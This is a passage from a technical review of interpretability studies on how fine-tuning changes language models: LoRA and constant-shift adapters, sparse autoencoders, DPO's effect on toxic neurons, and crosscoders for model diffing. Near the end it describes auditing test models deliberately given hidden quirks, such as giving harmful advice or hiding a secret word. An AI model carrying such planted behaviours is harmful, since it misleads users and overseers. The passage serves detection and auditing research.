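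The maps are the most serious difficulty. The model can't have learned from pretraining which word belongs to the letter K, so it must have learned the table from the fine-tuning data. Yet the shared component alone kept 74 per cent of the gain, and a shift adapter trained on a map did as well as LoRA. A constant vector can therefore carry new information. Similarly, a prompt that spelled out the table would be the same for every input, and the model would still look up a different word each time. Gröger and colleagues accept that the adaptation supplies the table and the base model supplies the ability to use one. So the success of a constant shift on some other task can't by itself show that the base model already had the relevant knowledge. The maps also cast doubt on the working assumption in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* that a constant vector can only amplify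 existing features.

The experiments on traits could hardly have shown an adapter adding new features, because the base model already had the abilities being trained. Gröger and colleagues produced the training answers by asking the base model itself to speak French or act like a pirate, then trained the adapter to give the same answers without those instructions.

Gröger and colleagues' best evidence for the larger claim comes from OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. They tried to make it answer in each of 42 non-Latin writing systems. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA produced 40 to 42 of them, the shift adapter produced only 7 or 8, and the LoRA adapters' shared components produced none. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter produced 38 to 41 and LoRA's shared component 37 to 40. So a constant shift can fail where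 LoRA succeeds, but it starts to work after more pretraining. This fits the wrapper account, in which fine-tuning adds a small adjustment to an existing ability, except that the adjustment here can include a table of its own.

### Dictionaries trained on the adapter's changes

Prasanth K looked for new features directly. He trained LoRA adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 for Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 general instructions. He then subtracted the base model's activations from the adapted model's and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,384 features on the differences for each rank at each of six layers. For comparison, he used Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on the base model's activations.

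For each new feature, Prasanth K found the most similar direction in the Gemma Scope dictionary. The average cosine similarity was about 0.071, and only 0.01 to 0.02 per cent of the new features had a match above 0.7. He also compared the 256 main directions of each pair of dictionaries, and the angles between the two sets averaged 74 degrees, where 90 would mean no overlap. When he passed the differences through Gemma Scope, the reconstruction error was larger than the difference at every layer and rank. He concludes that auditing a fine-tuned model with base-model tools may miss what the adapter contributes.

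Prasanth K acknowledges that the comparison lacks a baseline, which would be the similarity between two dictionaries trained separately on the same base model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained large SAEs on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights, and just 30 per cent of the features matched. Simpler SAEs are more consistent. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 that were roughly the type Prasanth K used. Between 76 and 81 per cent of their features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, where a match meant a cosine of 0.7 or more. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) reports an average best match of 0.940 between two SAEs of different sizes trained on an early layer of a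 chemistry model.

These figures come from other models, but all are so far above 0.02 per cent and 0.071 that random starting weights probably don't explain the mismatch. A different baseline causes more trouble. Prasanth K gives the similarity expected by chance as about zero, which is right for one pair of random directions. But he took the best of 16,384 matches for each feature. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√3584, or 0.0167, and the largest of 16,384 such values is typically about four standard deviations above zero:

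4 × 0.0167 ≈ 0.067

The median in his results is between 0.066 and 0.067, almost exactly what random directions would give. Two random sets of 256 directions would be about 77 degrees apart on average, so 74 degrees is only slightly closer than chance. The adapter's features might be unrelated to the base model's, or the dictionary might be full of SAE features that never switched on during training. Such features keep their random starting directions, so they would give the same numbers.

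A direction can have a low cosine with every base feature without being new. If 200 features point in mutually perpendicular directions, their equal-weighted sum has a cosine of 1/√200, or about 0.071, with each of them. A search for the closest match would classify the sum as unrelated to the base features, even though it consists entirely of them. A constant shift that raises many base features at once could give the same result. Two directions with a low cosine between them can also have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues retrained their steering vectors with different random seeds, the vectors had low cosines with one another but produced the same behaviour.

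### Differences are not activations

The large reconstruction errors have a more basic explanation. Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained to reconstruct whole activations, but Prasanth K gave them differences between activations. Suppose a typical activation is 100, and an SAE reconstructs each activation as 100 plus a few features. If the adapter raises an activation from 100 to 102, the SAE may reconstruct 102 well. But given only the difference, 2, it subtracts 100, finds no active feature for −98 and returns 100. The error is then 49 times the size of the difference.

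An auditor would normally feed the SAE the adapted model's full activations. The relevant test is whether the SAE's error is higher than on the base model, and whether the active features change in a way that accounts for the difference. Prasanth K's other measurements suggest that the change was modest. The CKA similarity between the base and adapted models' activations stayed above 0.93. In the last two layers he examined, even the differences between the two sets of activations had a CKA of 0.55 to 0.69 with the base model's activations, which does not suggest a separate set of features.

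The activation differences also include how frozen weights in later layers respond to the adapter's output, although Prasanth K equates the differences with that output alone (BAx). In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) put adapters only on the attention matrices of a small Qwen model, then intervened on each block to measure how far the prediction moved. The feed-forward blocks, which had no adapters, accounted for 58.4 per cent of the measured effect. A feature found in the activation differences may therefore be an old feature that a frozen layer activated in response to the adapter.

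Prasanth K's adapters gave the same outputs as the base model on his test prompts, so he could not test whether the features change what the model does. His warning about audits remains a possibility to check.

### New directions in the weights

The weight matrices give a stronger case that LoRA adapters add something new. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts. Each part measures the input along one direction, v, and writes to the output along another, u, with strength σ. The directions u and v are the matrix's singular vectors.

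Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the strongest singular vectors before and after fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, each still closely resembled one from the base model. LoRA often introduced strong vectors that resembled none of the old ones, which they call intruder dimensions. A vector y counts as an intruder if

maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are the base matrix's singular vectors and ε is a chosen threshold. In Llama-2-7B they found intruders at ranks up to 256. At rank 2,048, an adapter trained on mathematics had none.

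Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, attribute the contrast to how concentrated the update is. They calculate a threshold from the base matrix, and an intruder appears when the update's strongest direction exceeds it and is not aligned with the matrix's existing singular vectors, strong or weak. LoRA has to fit its whole change into a few directions. In the two models they tested, full fine-tuning spread its change over roughly 350 to 390 directions, and the strongest typically reached less than 1 per cent of the threshold.

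LoRA therefore doesn't always produce intruders. With rank-256 adapters, Xie and Alanwar found them in 91 per cent of Mistral's adapted matrices and in none of OLMo-2's. Halving the learning rate reduced Mistral's share to 27 per cent. Their formula predicted the threshold to within a factor of two for 82 per cent of matrices, which was no better than assigning every matrix the measured median for its adapter. However, using the median requires measuring the thresholds first and doesn't identify which matrices are most at risk.

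An intruder at full strength can be mostly a side effect of fine-tuning, so an analyst who finds one might mistake it for the skill that fine-tuning taught. Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix of a Llama model trained on mathematics. Reducing these intruders to 30 per cent of their strength lowered test accuracy by only 0.1 per cent, but it undid a third of the damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's other abilities. The intruders may still have contributed to the skill at that reduced strength.

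A new direction in the weights can also produce a constant shift. A singular part adds σ(v · z)u to the output. If v lies mostly along the average activation, v · z is nearly the same for every input, so the intruder adds nearly the same vector each time. If v responds to something that varies, such as whether the text is code, the intruder creates a new conditional link. We can't tell these cases apart from the weights alone. Gröger and colleagues found that full fine-tuning moved activations about as uniformly as LoRA did, with cosines of 0.90 and 0.91, so the difference in weight structure need not produce a similar difference in the activations.

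### Reading a rank-1 adapter

In a rank-1 adapter, A is a single direction, so A · z is one number per token. The adapter adds that number times the fixed vector B, so only the number varies from token to token. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained such adapters on an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion weights, using 1,000 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They adapted seven matrices in each of 64 layers, which gives 448 readable numbers for every token.

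The adapter achieved 73 to 90 per cent of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three benchmarks. On competition mathematics problems, for instance, accuracy rose from 23 per cent to 50 per cent with the adapter and to 60 per cent with full fine-tuning.

Ward and colleagues collected the passages where each number was largest and had another language model describe them. One number was large at the word "Wait", which reasoning models often use when they begin to reconsider. Another was large at single-letter variables in mathematics. The language model judged that 22 per cent of the 448 numbers had one clear meaning, about the same share as for ordinary neurons in the base model. Ward and colleagues then trained an SAE on all 448 numbers together, and 62 per cent of its features had one clear meaning.

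This can still fit the constant-shift account if changes in the number, such as its rise at "Wait", have little effect on the model's behaviour. The labels describe when the number is large, and Ward and colleagues could not establish that the directions cause the behaviour they are named after. When they steered the model along these directions, they saw a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the normal strength, at which point the model often kept backtracking. Clear labels are weak evidence in any case. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could still get high scores for the quality of their explanations.

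### An experiment that would separate the accounts

The two accounts agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both studies found that rank made little difference, whether to accuracy in one study or to the geometry of the features in the other. Both accounts also allow the adapter to change the base model's activations. A constant vector that combines many base features would fit both the successful interventions and the low cosine similarities.

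One could test the constant-shift account directly on Ward and colleagues' adapter by fixing each of its 448 numbers at its average over many tokens. If the model still solved the extra problems, it would not need the variation that the labels describe, and an explanation that cited the "Wait" direction would name a feature the model does not depend on. If the gain disappeared, the constant-shift account would fail for long reasoning, which Gröger and colleagues' tasks hardly cover. One could then let the numbers vary again a few at a time to find which ones matter.

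To test for new features, researchers would need an adapter that clearly changes the model's behaviour. They could train one SAE on the adapted model's full activations and two on the base model's, and look for features that the two base SAEs share but the adapted one lacks, or the reverse. An adapter with random weights would show how many mismatches arise without any learning. They could then replace the trained adapter with its shared component. New features that remained active on the same inputs would owe their selectivity to the frozen layers. If they vanished and the behaviour went with them, the input-specific part of the adapter would be doing real work, and removing those features one by one would show which of them the behaviour needs. (Crosscoders, which learn the features of both models together, are another way to make this comparison.)

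Even clear evidence for a constant shift wouldn't show where the knowledge came from, as the lookup table illustrates. Finding that out requires test cases whose answers can't be worked out from the fine-tuning data alone. The training data for the maps included every first letter, so the shift adapter could store all 26 words. If the researchers had left out the letter K, an adapter could have supplied its word only by luck. But Mehri and Schütze's models could often give the right emblem for a city that was missing from the training data, because the base model already knew the city's continent.

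## Preference training that reduced toxic output

Researchers have given two explanations for how direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, makes the model's text less toxic. The first, from 2024, centred on a small set of neurons that promote insults and swear words. A later re-examination found that these neurons account for only a minor part of the effect.

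### Neurons that promote toxic words

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model with 24 layers. Each layer has a feed-forward block of 4,096 neurons, and the block's output is the sum

Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = GeLU(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the block's input, and the key vector kᵢ and value vector vᵢ are lists of weights belonging to neuron i. The key vector determines the strength of the neuron's response, mᵢ. GeLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. The block multiplies vᵢ by mᵢ and adds the result to a running total that passes from layer to layer. The model chooses the next token by comparing this total with one vector per token, so researchers can calculate which tokens each value vector makes more probable.

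Lee and colleagues trained a probe on the last layer's activations that separated toxic online comments from harmless ones with 94 per cent accuracy. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many of these promoted swear words, insults or sexual terms. When the researchers subtracted one of these vectors from the last layer's activations, the average toxicity score of the model's text fell from 0.453 to 0.305. An automated tool scored the model's continuations of 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out extremely toxic text.

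For DPO, they built 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, one harmless and one toxic. Training on about 6,000 of these pairs lowered the score to 0.208. They had used the probe to generate the toxic continuations, so the same direction helped define toxicity in the training data and select the neurons. This may make the selected neurons look more important than they would be for toxic text written by people.

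### Small changes that add up

After DPO, every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, including the key and value vectors of the toxic neurons. Yet the toxic neurons responded less strongly to the same prompts, a change that an analyst who compared only the weights might miss. Since the neurons' key vectors had hardly changed, the weaker responses must have come from changes in their inputs.

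Lee and colleagues traced the new inputs to slight movements of many value vectors in earlier layers. Most had moved opposite to the change in the input. This makes sense because most of GPT-2's neurons have small negative responses most of the time, and multiplying a vector by a negative number reverses its direction.

In an invented example, a toxic neuron's key vector k has length 1, and its product with the input, k · x, is 1.5, which gives a response of about 1.40. About 40,000 neurons in earlier layers each have a response of −0.05, and DPO moves each of their value vectors by 0.001 in the direction of k. Each move changes k · x by −0.05 × 0.001 = −0.00005, for a total change of −2. The product falls to −0.5 and the toxic neuron's response falls to about −0.15, although no single weight has changed much.

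Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO learned an offset, spread over many layers, that steers activity away from the inputs that trigger toxic neurons. They contrast this with the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found in late layers. They suggest that DPO spreads its changes because its loss discourages the model from drifting away from the original. This is a hypothesis, and a low learning rate could also keep every weight close to its starting value.

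Subtracting a toxic vector shows that the vector can affect toxicity, and the toxic neurons' weaker responses show that DPO affected them. Neither result shows how much of DPO's effect depends on those neurons.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Andrew Lee, the earlier study's first author, measured how much of the drop in toxicity comes from quieting toxic neurons in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They trained four models with DPO on the earlier study's pairs. Then, in each base model, they set chosen neurons to their average responses in the DPO-trained version and let the other neurons respond normally. If DPO works by quieting toxic neurons, changing those neurons alone should reproduce most of the drop.

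The 256 neurons closest to the probe reproduced only 24 per cent of the drop in toxic output in GPT-2 and as little as 2.5 per cent in Gemma. A stricter selection, limited to neurons whose ten most promoted tokens included a toxic one, reproduced 20 per cent in GPT-2 and at most 2 per cent in the other models.

Yang and colleagues then calculated how much each neuron's contribution along the probe direction w had fallen:

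Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ before DPO − mᵢvᵢ after DPO) · w/‖w‖

After DPO, between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons contributed less toxicity and the rest contributed more, so the drop in toxicity was the net result of many small shifts. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether the neuron's value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's response was positive or negative before DPO. They then changed one group after another in the base model. The table gives the share of DPO's effect that this reproduced, calculated from their toxicity scores.

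| Neurons set to their post-DPO averages | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 256 closest to the probe | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| Group 1: towards toxicity, positive response | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Group 1 and group 2: away from toxicity, negative response | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| Groups 1 and 2 and group 3: towards toxicity, negative response | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
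| All four groups (the fourth: away from toxicity, positive response) | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

Some figures exceed 100 per cent, probably because the procedure leaves out the neurons that DPO had shifted towards toxicity.

The differences between rows can depend on the order in which the groups are added, because the neurons' effects do not simply add up. In Mistral, the first group of about 71,000 neurons reproduces 2 per cent of the drop, but the 256 neurons closest to the probe reproduce 16 per cent. In Llama, the fourth group raises the total by 44 points, but it might add more or less if it came first.

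Yang and colleagues report that, in the four groups, neurons pointing towards toxicity shifted down and neurons pointing away from it shifted up. This is nearly true by definition, since the value vectors hardly moved and the groups contain only neurons whose toxic contribution fell. Across all neurons, the correlation between a neuron's shift and its closeness to the probe was at most 0.004, so DPO seems not to have singled out the neurons that look toxic.

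Yang and colleagues ran a better test of the distributed account, one that did not use the DPO-trained models' activations. They took the 55 per cent of neurons most similar to the probe and changed each neuron's activation by 1 per cent, in whichever direction should reduce toxicity. In all four models, the resulting toxicity scores were as low as DPO's or lower, though the text overlapped somewhat less with real Wikipedia continuations. Tiny, widespread shifts can therefore reduce toxicity as much as DPO does, so it is plausible that DPO's own shifts account for its effect.

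The larger figures in the table are somewhat uncertain because holding half of a model's neurons at constant values might itself change what the model writes. Setting those neurons to the base model's averages would show by how much. The labels "towards" and "away from" toxicity also depend on using a single probe. When Yang and colleagues used three directions to describe toxicity in GPT-2, about 75 per cent of value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one direction and away from it on another.

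### What the simpler explanation gets wrong

In Llama, quieting the 256 most toxic-looking neurons reproduced only 3 per cent of DPO's effect. If the DPO-trained model answers a provocation politely, an analyst would therefore be wrong to explain the answer by saying that DPO quieted its toxic neurons, even though those neurons exist, are correctly labelled and may well be quieter than before. In GPT-2, where the figure is 24 per cent, the same explanation would be seriously incomplete rather than wrong.

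Removing a toxic vector makes the base model's text less toxic, but DPO can get the same result through other changes. Because the neurons are relevant to toxic text, they are easy to mistake for the cause of the improvement. To show that a set of neurons caused it, researchers have to change only those neurons, by the amount that training changed them, and measure how much of the improvement appears.

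Much of Lee and colleagues' account holds up under this test. DPO did leave the toxic vectors almost intact and spread small changes over many layers. The two studies differ on how those changes reduce toxicity. Lee and colleagues say the changes keep a few toxic neurons from firing. According to the second study, small shifts in a great many neurons reduce toxicity directly, and the toxic neurons account for only a minor part of the total reduction.

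### One direction, one layer or many neurons

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) give a simpler account of preference training in *D-STEER*, arguing that DPO mainly pushes activations along one direction. They compared a 7-billion-weight Llama-family model before and after DPO and found that each prompt's change in final-layer activations had a cosine similarity in the high 0.9s with the average change.

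This is compatible with the distributed account, because thousands of small contributions can add up to a similar shift on every prompt. Lee and colleagues had seen a consistent shift at layer 19 of GPT-2. A high cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, because even random adapters produced one in Gröger and colleagues' work.

Raina and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. If h(x) is the final activation and e₊ and e₋ are the output vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens, then

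log π(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x) = h(x) · (e₊ − e₋)

Training can increase this difference by moving h(x) along e₊ − e₋. But the equation is exact only when the model uses the same activation to choose between two tokens. Once two answers differ by a word, the model predicts their next tokens from different activations. The direction e₊ − e₋ also depends on the pair of tokens, so the equation does not imply a single direction for all preferences.

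*MetaSteer* (2026) offers some evidence that one direction is often not enough to describe the effect of training. It used the DPO loss to train low-rank changes to attention matrices, then compared the resulting shifts with a single average direction for each of 150 concepts. One direction approximated broad changes, such as a switch of language or output format, fairly well. It was a poorer fit for changes that depend on context, such as how to frame an argument.

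Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, argues instead that preference training works through a narrow band of middle layers. He copied activations from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much this raised the probability of the preferred answers in 80 pairs. The effect was concentrated around layer 8 of 16.

The relevant changes may lie in earlier layers, because the copied activations also include those layers' effects. Layer 8 also stood out in a regression, but its coefficient was negative, so larger differences between the models at that layer were associated with smaller gains. The two models also differ by all of instruction tuning, so comparing them is a poor way to isolate the effect of preference training. The study used only one pair of small models and 80 examples, so it is much weaker evidence than the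 four-model experiment.

Whether changes are spread out may depend more on the training method than on toxicity itself. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) used the same toxicity pairs with a different objective in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. They trained a small second network to classify each token's activation as coming from a toxic or a harmless continuation, and trained the language model to make the two indistinguishable. Another term in the objective keeps the language model's predictions on harmless text close to the original model's.

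Their method changed the neurons most aligned with toxicity more than other neurons, whereas DPO made small, diffuse changes. On GPT-2 Small, their method also reduced toxicity on the rejected examples to 0.096, compared with 0.151 for DPO. The maps of where each method changed the model come from a sample prompt, so they don't establish how general the contrast is. Still, they suggest that an analyst can't assume every model trained on these pairs avoids toxic text in the same way.

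### Does the model represent the preference it was trained on?

A model can produce preferred answers without having learned the preference behind them. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the difference. Training on feedback changes a model's activations, and they call the changes that improve its performance on that feedback "learned feedback patterns".

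In their main experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to make three small language models write positive film reviews. They calculated the reward from a published list of words that people had rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). A text's reward was the sum of its words' ratings divided by 5, with limits at −10 and 10. The researchers therefore knew exactly what preference the models should have learned.

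To estimate what the model had learned, they took sentences such as "That movie was great" and swapped the last word for "okay" or "awful". They recorded activations in the five feed-forward layers whose weights had changed most, and passed them through sparse autoencoders. They used the distance between "great" and "okay" as a positive score and the distance between "awful" and "okay" as a negative one. They then trained a probe to predict these scores from the activations and compared its predictions with the word list.

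For example, the list rates "precious" at 2.7, so each use added 0.54 to the reward. The probe's estimate for one of the models, GPT-Neo-125m, was −0.81, which would make the word mildly negative. The probe's estimates were closer for "loved" (2.0, against a true 2.9) and "bad" (−2.29, against −2.5).

Marks and colleagues measured the overall match with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of items in two rankings. It is 1 if all pairs are in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The values for the three models were 0.023, 0.042 and 0.093. Only the highest differed significantly from zero, and even that value means only about 55 per cent of pairs were in the right order.

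These figures are hard to reconcile with the study's other results. The probes gave 76 to 92 per cent of words the correct sign, which should produce a much higher tau if the list has plenty of both positive and negative words. The eleven randomly sampled words listed for GPT-Neo have a tau of about 0.56, compared with the reported 0.023. Perhaps the calculations covered different sets of words or texts. The low figures are weak evidence that the models failed to learn the preference, especially since the probe could be at fault.

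Marks and colleagues used DPO to train some models to be helpful and harmless and others to be toxic. Here the probes had the coarser task of separating rewarded from unrewarded texts, and their accuracy was at least 99.8 per cent. They did equally well for both kinds of training, even though these reward opposite texts, so they may only have detected whether a text was toxic. A model can represent that regardless of its preferences.

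An intervention gave more direct but modest evidence that the models use such features. The researchers used GPT-4 to pick out features that seemed related to positive sentiment, then set those features to zero. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, but stayed at 1.43 in the third.

A base model trained on many film reviews probably already distinguishes "great" from "awful". Running the same probes and interventions on the base models would show how much of the measured pattern came from the feedback.

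## Features that seem new after chat training or narrow training

A crosscoder can compare a chat model with its base model across tens of thousands of features at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, which they described as preliminary work. The comparison produces a list of features that the chat model has and the base model seems to lack, but many of these features did not come from chat training.

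### How a feature comes to count as "chat-only"

A crosscoder takes both models' activations on the same text and gives each feature j a single strength, fⱼ, which applies to both models. It then approximates the two activations as

base activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼbⱼ + constant

chat activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼcⱼ + constant

The decoder vectors bⱼ and cⱼ are what feature j adds to each model's activation. If the base model has no use for a feature, training should shrink bⱼ to zero length. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors:

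Δ = ½ [1 + (‖c‖ − ‖b‖) / max(‖c‖, ‖b‖)]

Δ is 0.5 if the vectors are equally long and 1 if the base vector is zero. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using a crosscoder with 73,728 features. They called a feature chat-only if Δ was at least 0.9, and found 3,176 chat-only, 1,437 base-only and 53,569 shared features.

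A zero vector shows only that the crosscoder could work without that vector. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the vector can be zero even though the base model has the feature.

### Complete shrinkage

The original crosscoder learns by minimising its reconstruction error plus a penalty, called an L1 penalty:

μ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

The penalty keeps most features inactive on any given text, but it also increases with the length of every decoder vector. If a feature contributes only a little to the base model's activations, training may therefore set its base decoder vector to zero. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

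Suppose that a feature, whenever it is present, has a strength of 1 and adds 6 to the chat model's activation and 2 to the base model's. Suppose also that the training loss for each model is the squared error plus 4 times the vector's length. For a chat vector of length s, the loss is (6 − s)² + 4s, which is lowest at s = 4, where it is 20. For a base vector of length s, the loss is (2 − s)² + 4s, which is 8 at the correct length of 2, 5 at a length of 1 and lowest at zero, where it is 4. Training therefore settles on lengths of 4 and 0, which makes Δ equal to 1. The feature counts as chat-only, although the base model has it at a third of the chat model's strength.

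### Latent decoupling

The other cause can affect features that are equally strong in both models. Suppose a feature adds 3 to each model's activation. The crosscoder can represent it as one shared feature, with a penalty proportional to 3 + 3. It can also use two features, one with only a chat vector and one with only a base vector, for a penalty of (0 + 3) + (3 + 0). The reconstruction and total penalty are the same, so training doesn't favour the shared version. If the crosscoder learns the pair, the feature with the chat vector looks chat-only. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling ("latent" is their word for a feature), and it can also happen when several other features together represent the same information in the base model.

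Researchers found 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 per cent of these pairs, the two features were mostly active on different texts, so the models use the same direction in different contexts. An analyst who called the chat-only feature new would be wrong about its origin but right that chat training had changed it.

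### Testing the features with latent scaling

To find these false cases, Minder and colleagues take a feature's chat vector and calculate how much of it the base model's activations contain. They choose the number β that minimises

Σₓ ‖β f(x) c − h(x)‖²

where h(x) is the base model's activation on text x. They do the same for the chat model and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the base model lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the chat vector has length 4 and the feature really adds 2 and 6, so the two values of β are 0.5 and 1.5. The ratio is 0.33, which exposes the zero vector as an artefact.

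A variant of the test distinguishes the two causes. With complete shrinkage, the feature's contribution is in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, while with latent decoupling it is in the reconstructed part, because other features have supplied it. Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the unreconstructed part and below 0.5 for the reconstructed part.

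They also trained crosscoders with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which has no penalty on vector length, so shrinking a base vector has no benefit. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest features active, about 100 per token in the Gemma experiment, and sets the rest to zero, so splitting a shared feature in two uses two of those places instead of one. The table shows how many features appeared to exist only in the fine-tuned model, and how many of those were false by a fairly lenient standard (a ratio above 0.6). In the last two rows, the base model had already been fine-tuned.

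| Fine-tuned model | L1 penalty: apparent new features | L1 penalty: false | BatchTopK: apparent new features | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK shortened the list and also yielded more features with both ratios below 0.2. Among the 3,176 features with the highest Δ in each Gemma crosscoder, Minder and colleagues counted 301 such features with BatchTopK and 13 with the L1 penalty.

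### What remained specific to chat

Most of the surviving features in Gemma have clear meanings. Several respond to different grounds for refusing a request. One was strongly active on a hostile remark about French people but not on a question about building a bomb. Others respond when the user states something false, asks for a summary or specifies the length of the answer. Another responds to questions about the model's own experiences, with an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?"

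Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the model's behaviour. They added the features' contributions to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK features, the half with the highest Δ closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, measured by KL divergence over the second to tenth tokens of a response. The other half closed 6 per cent. With the L1 penalty, ranking by Δ did not identify the features that mattered.

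The list of features is still incomplete. Over full responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder could not reconstruct contained at least as much information about chat behaviour as all its features combined.

A "chat-specific" feature may have existed before chat training. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different texts. The problem may be common, because 40 per cent of the chat-only features are mainly active on the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. A base model has probably seen few such markers, so it might have a feature for requests that deserve a refusal, for example, but not activate it at a marker.

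### Crosscoders designed to find differences

BatchTopK found no new features in the medical and reasoning models. Perhaps there were none in the middle layer, but the method could also have missed them, because it favours shared features. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared feature reduces the error by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive one reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. The shared feature is selected because its total is 1.2, even though the exclusive one reduces the error more in the model that has it. The exclusive features that are selected can be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues observed in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features tend to be active on many texts and to respond to several unrelated things.

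*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses this bias with a dedicated-feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, it recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier designs did, especially with a small dictionary, but it generally also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking a false positive.

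The trade is less attractive for explaining where a feature came from, because the design forces the dedicated features to have a zero vector for the other model. The zero is therefore no longer evidence that a feature is exclusive to one model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken checked exclusivity separately. They used a linear map to translate a feature's vector into the other model, added it to that model's activations and had a language model judge whether the behaviour changed in the same way. They compared separately developed models, such as Llama and Qwen, so their results don't show how well the design works on a model and its own base.

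Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) designed the *Delta-Crosscoder* for fine-tuning on a narrow topic. It reserves 80 per cent of its features for differences between the models and adds a second error term:

‖(h_ft − h_base) − Σⱼ fⱼ(cⱼ − bⱼ)‖²

Here h_ft and h_base are the fine-tuned and base models' activations, cⱼ now belongs to the fine-tuned model, and the sum covers only the reserved features. These features therefore have to account for what changed, however small the change. Some of the training text is general prompts with answers from one model or the other, so that the effects of fine-tuning show up more often.

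Kassem and colleagues tried it on ten models, each of which researchers had deliberately given one known peculiarity. Six gave harmful advice, two treated invented facts as true, one played a game in which it had to hide the word "gold", and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Most of the base models had already been instruction-trained. A method succeeded if one of its leading features could change the relevant behaviour and was most strongly active on texts that fit that behaviour.

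| Method | Test models recovered, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active features | 4 |
| BatchTopK, 400 active features | 4 |

The third figure may be too low, because Kassem and colleagues name five models that this version recovered. They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to check that the method doesn't produce false differences, and the decoder vectors were almost equally long. This is an easy test, since identical models have identical activations. A model fine-tuned on varied, harmless text would be a harder test.

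The features also worked in the base models. One test model had learned from invented documents that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. Its base model rejected the claim but accepted it after Kassem and colleagues added the feature's vector to its activations. This doesn't mean the base model already had the feature, because the claim came from the researchers' documents. The vector must have supplied at least some of the content, as the constant-shift adapters did with the lookup table.

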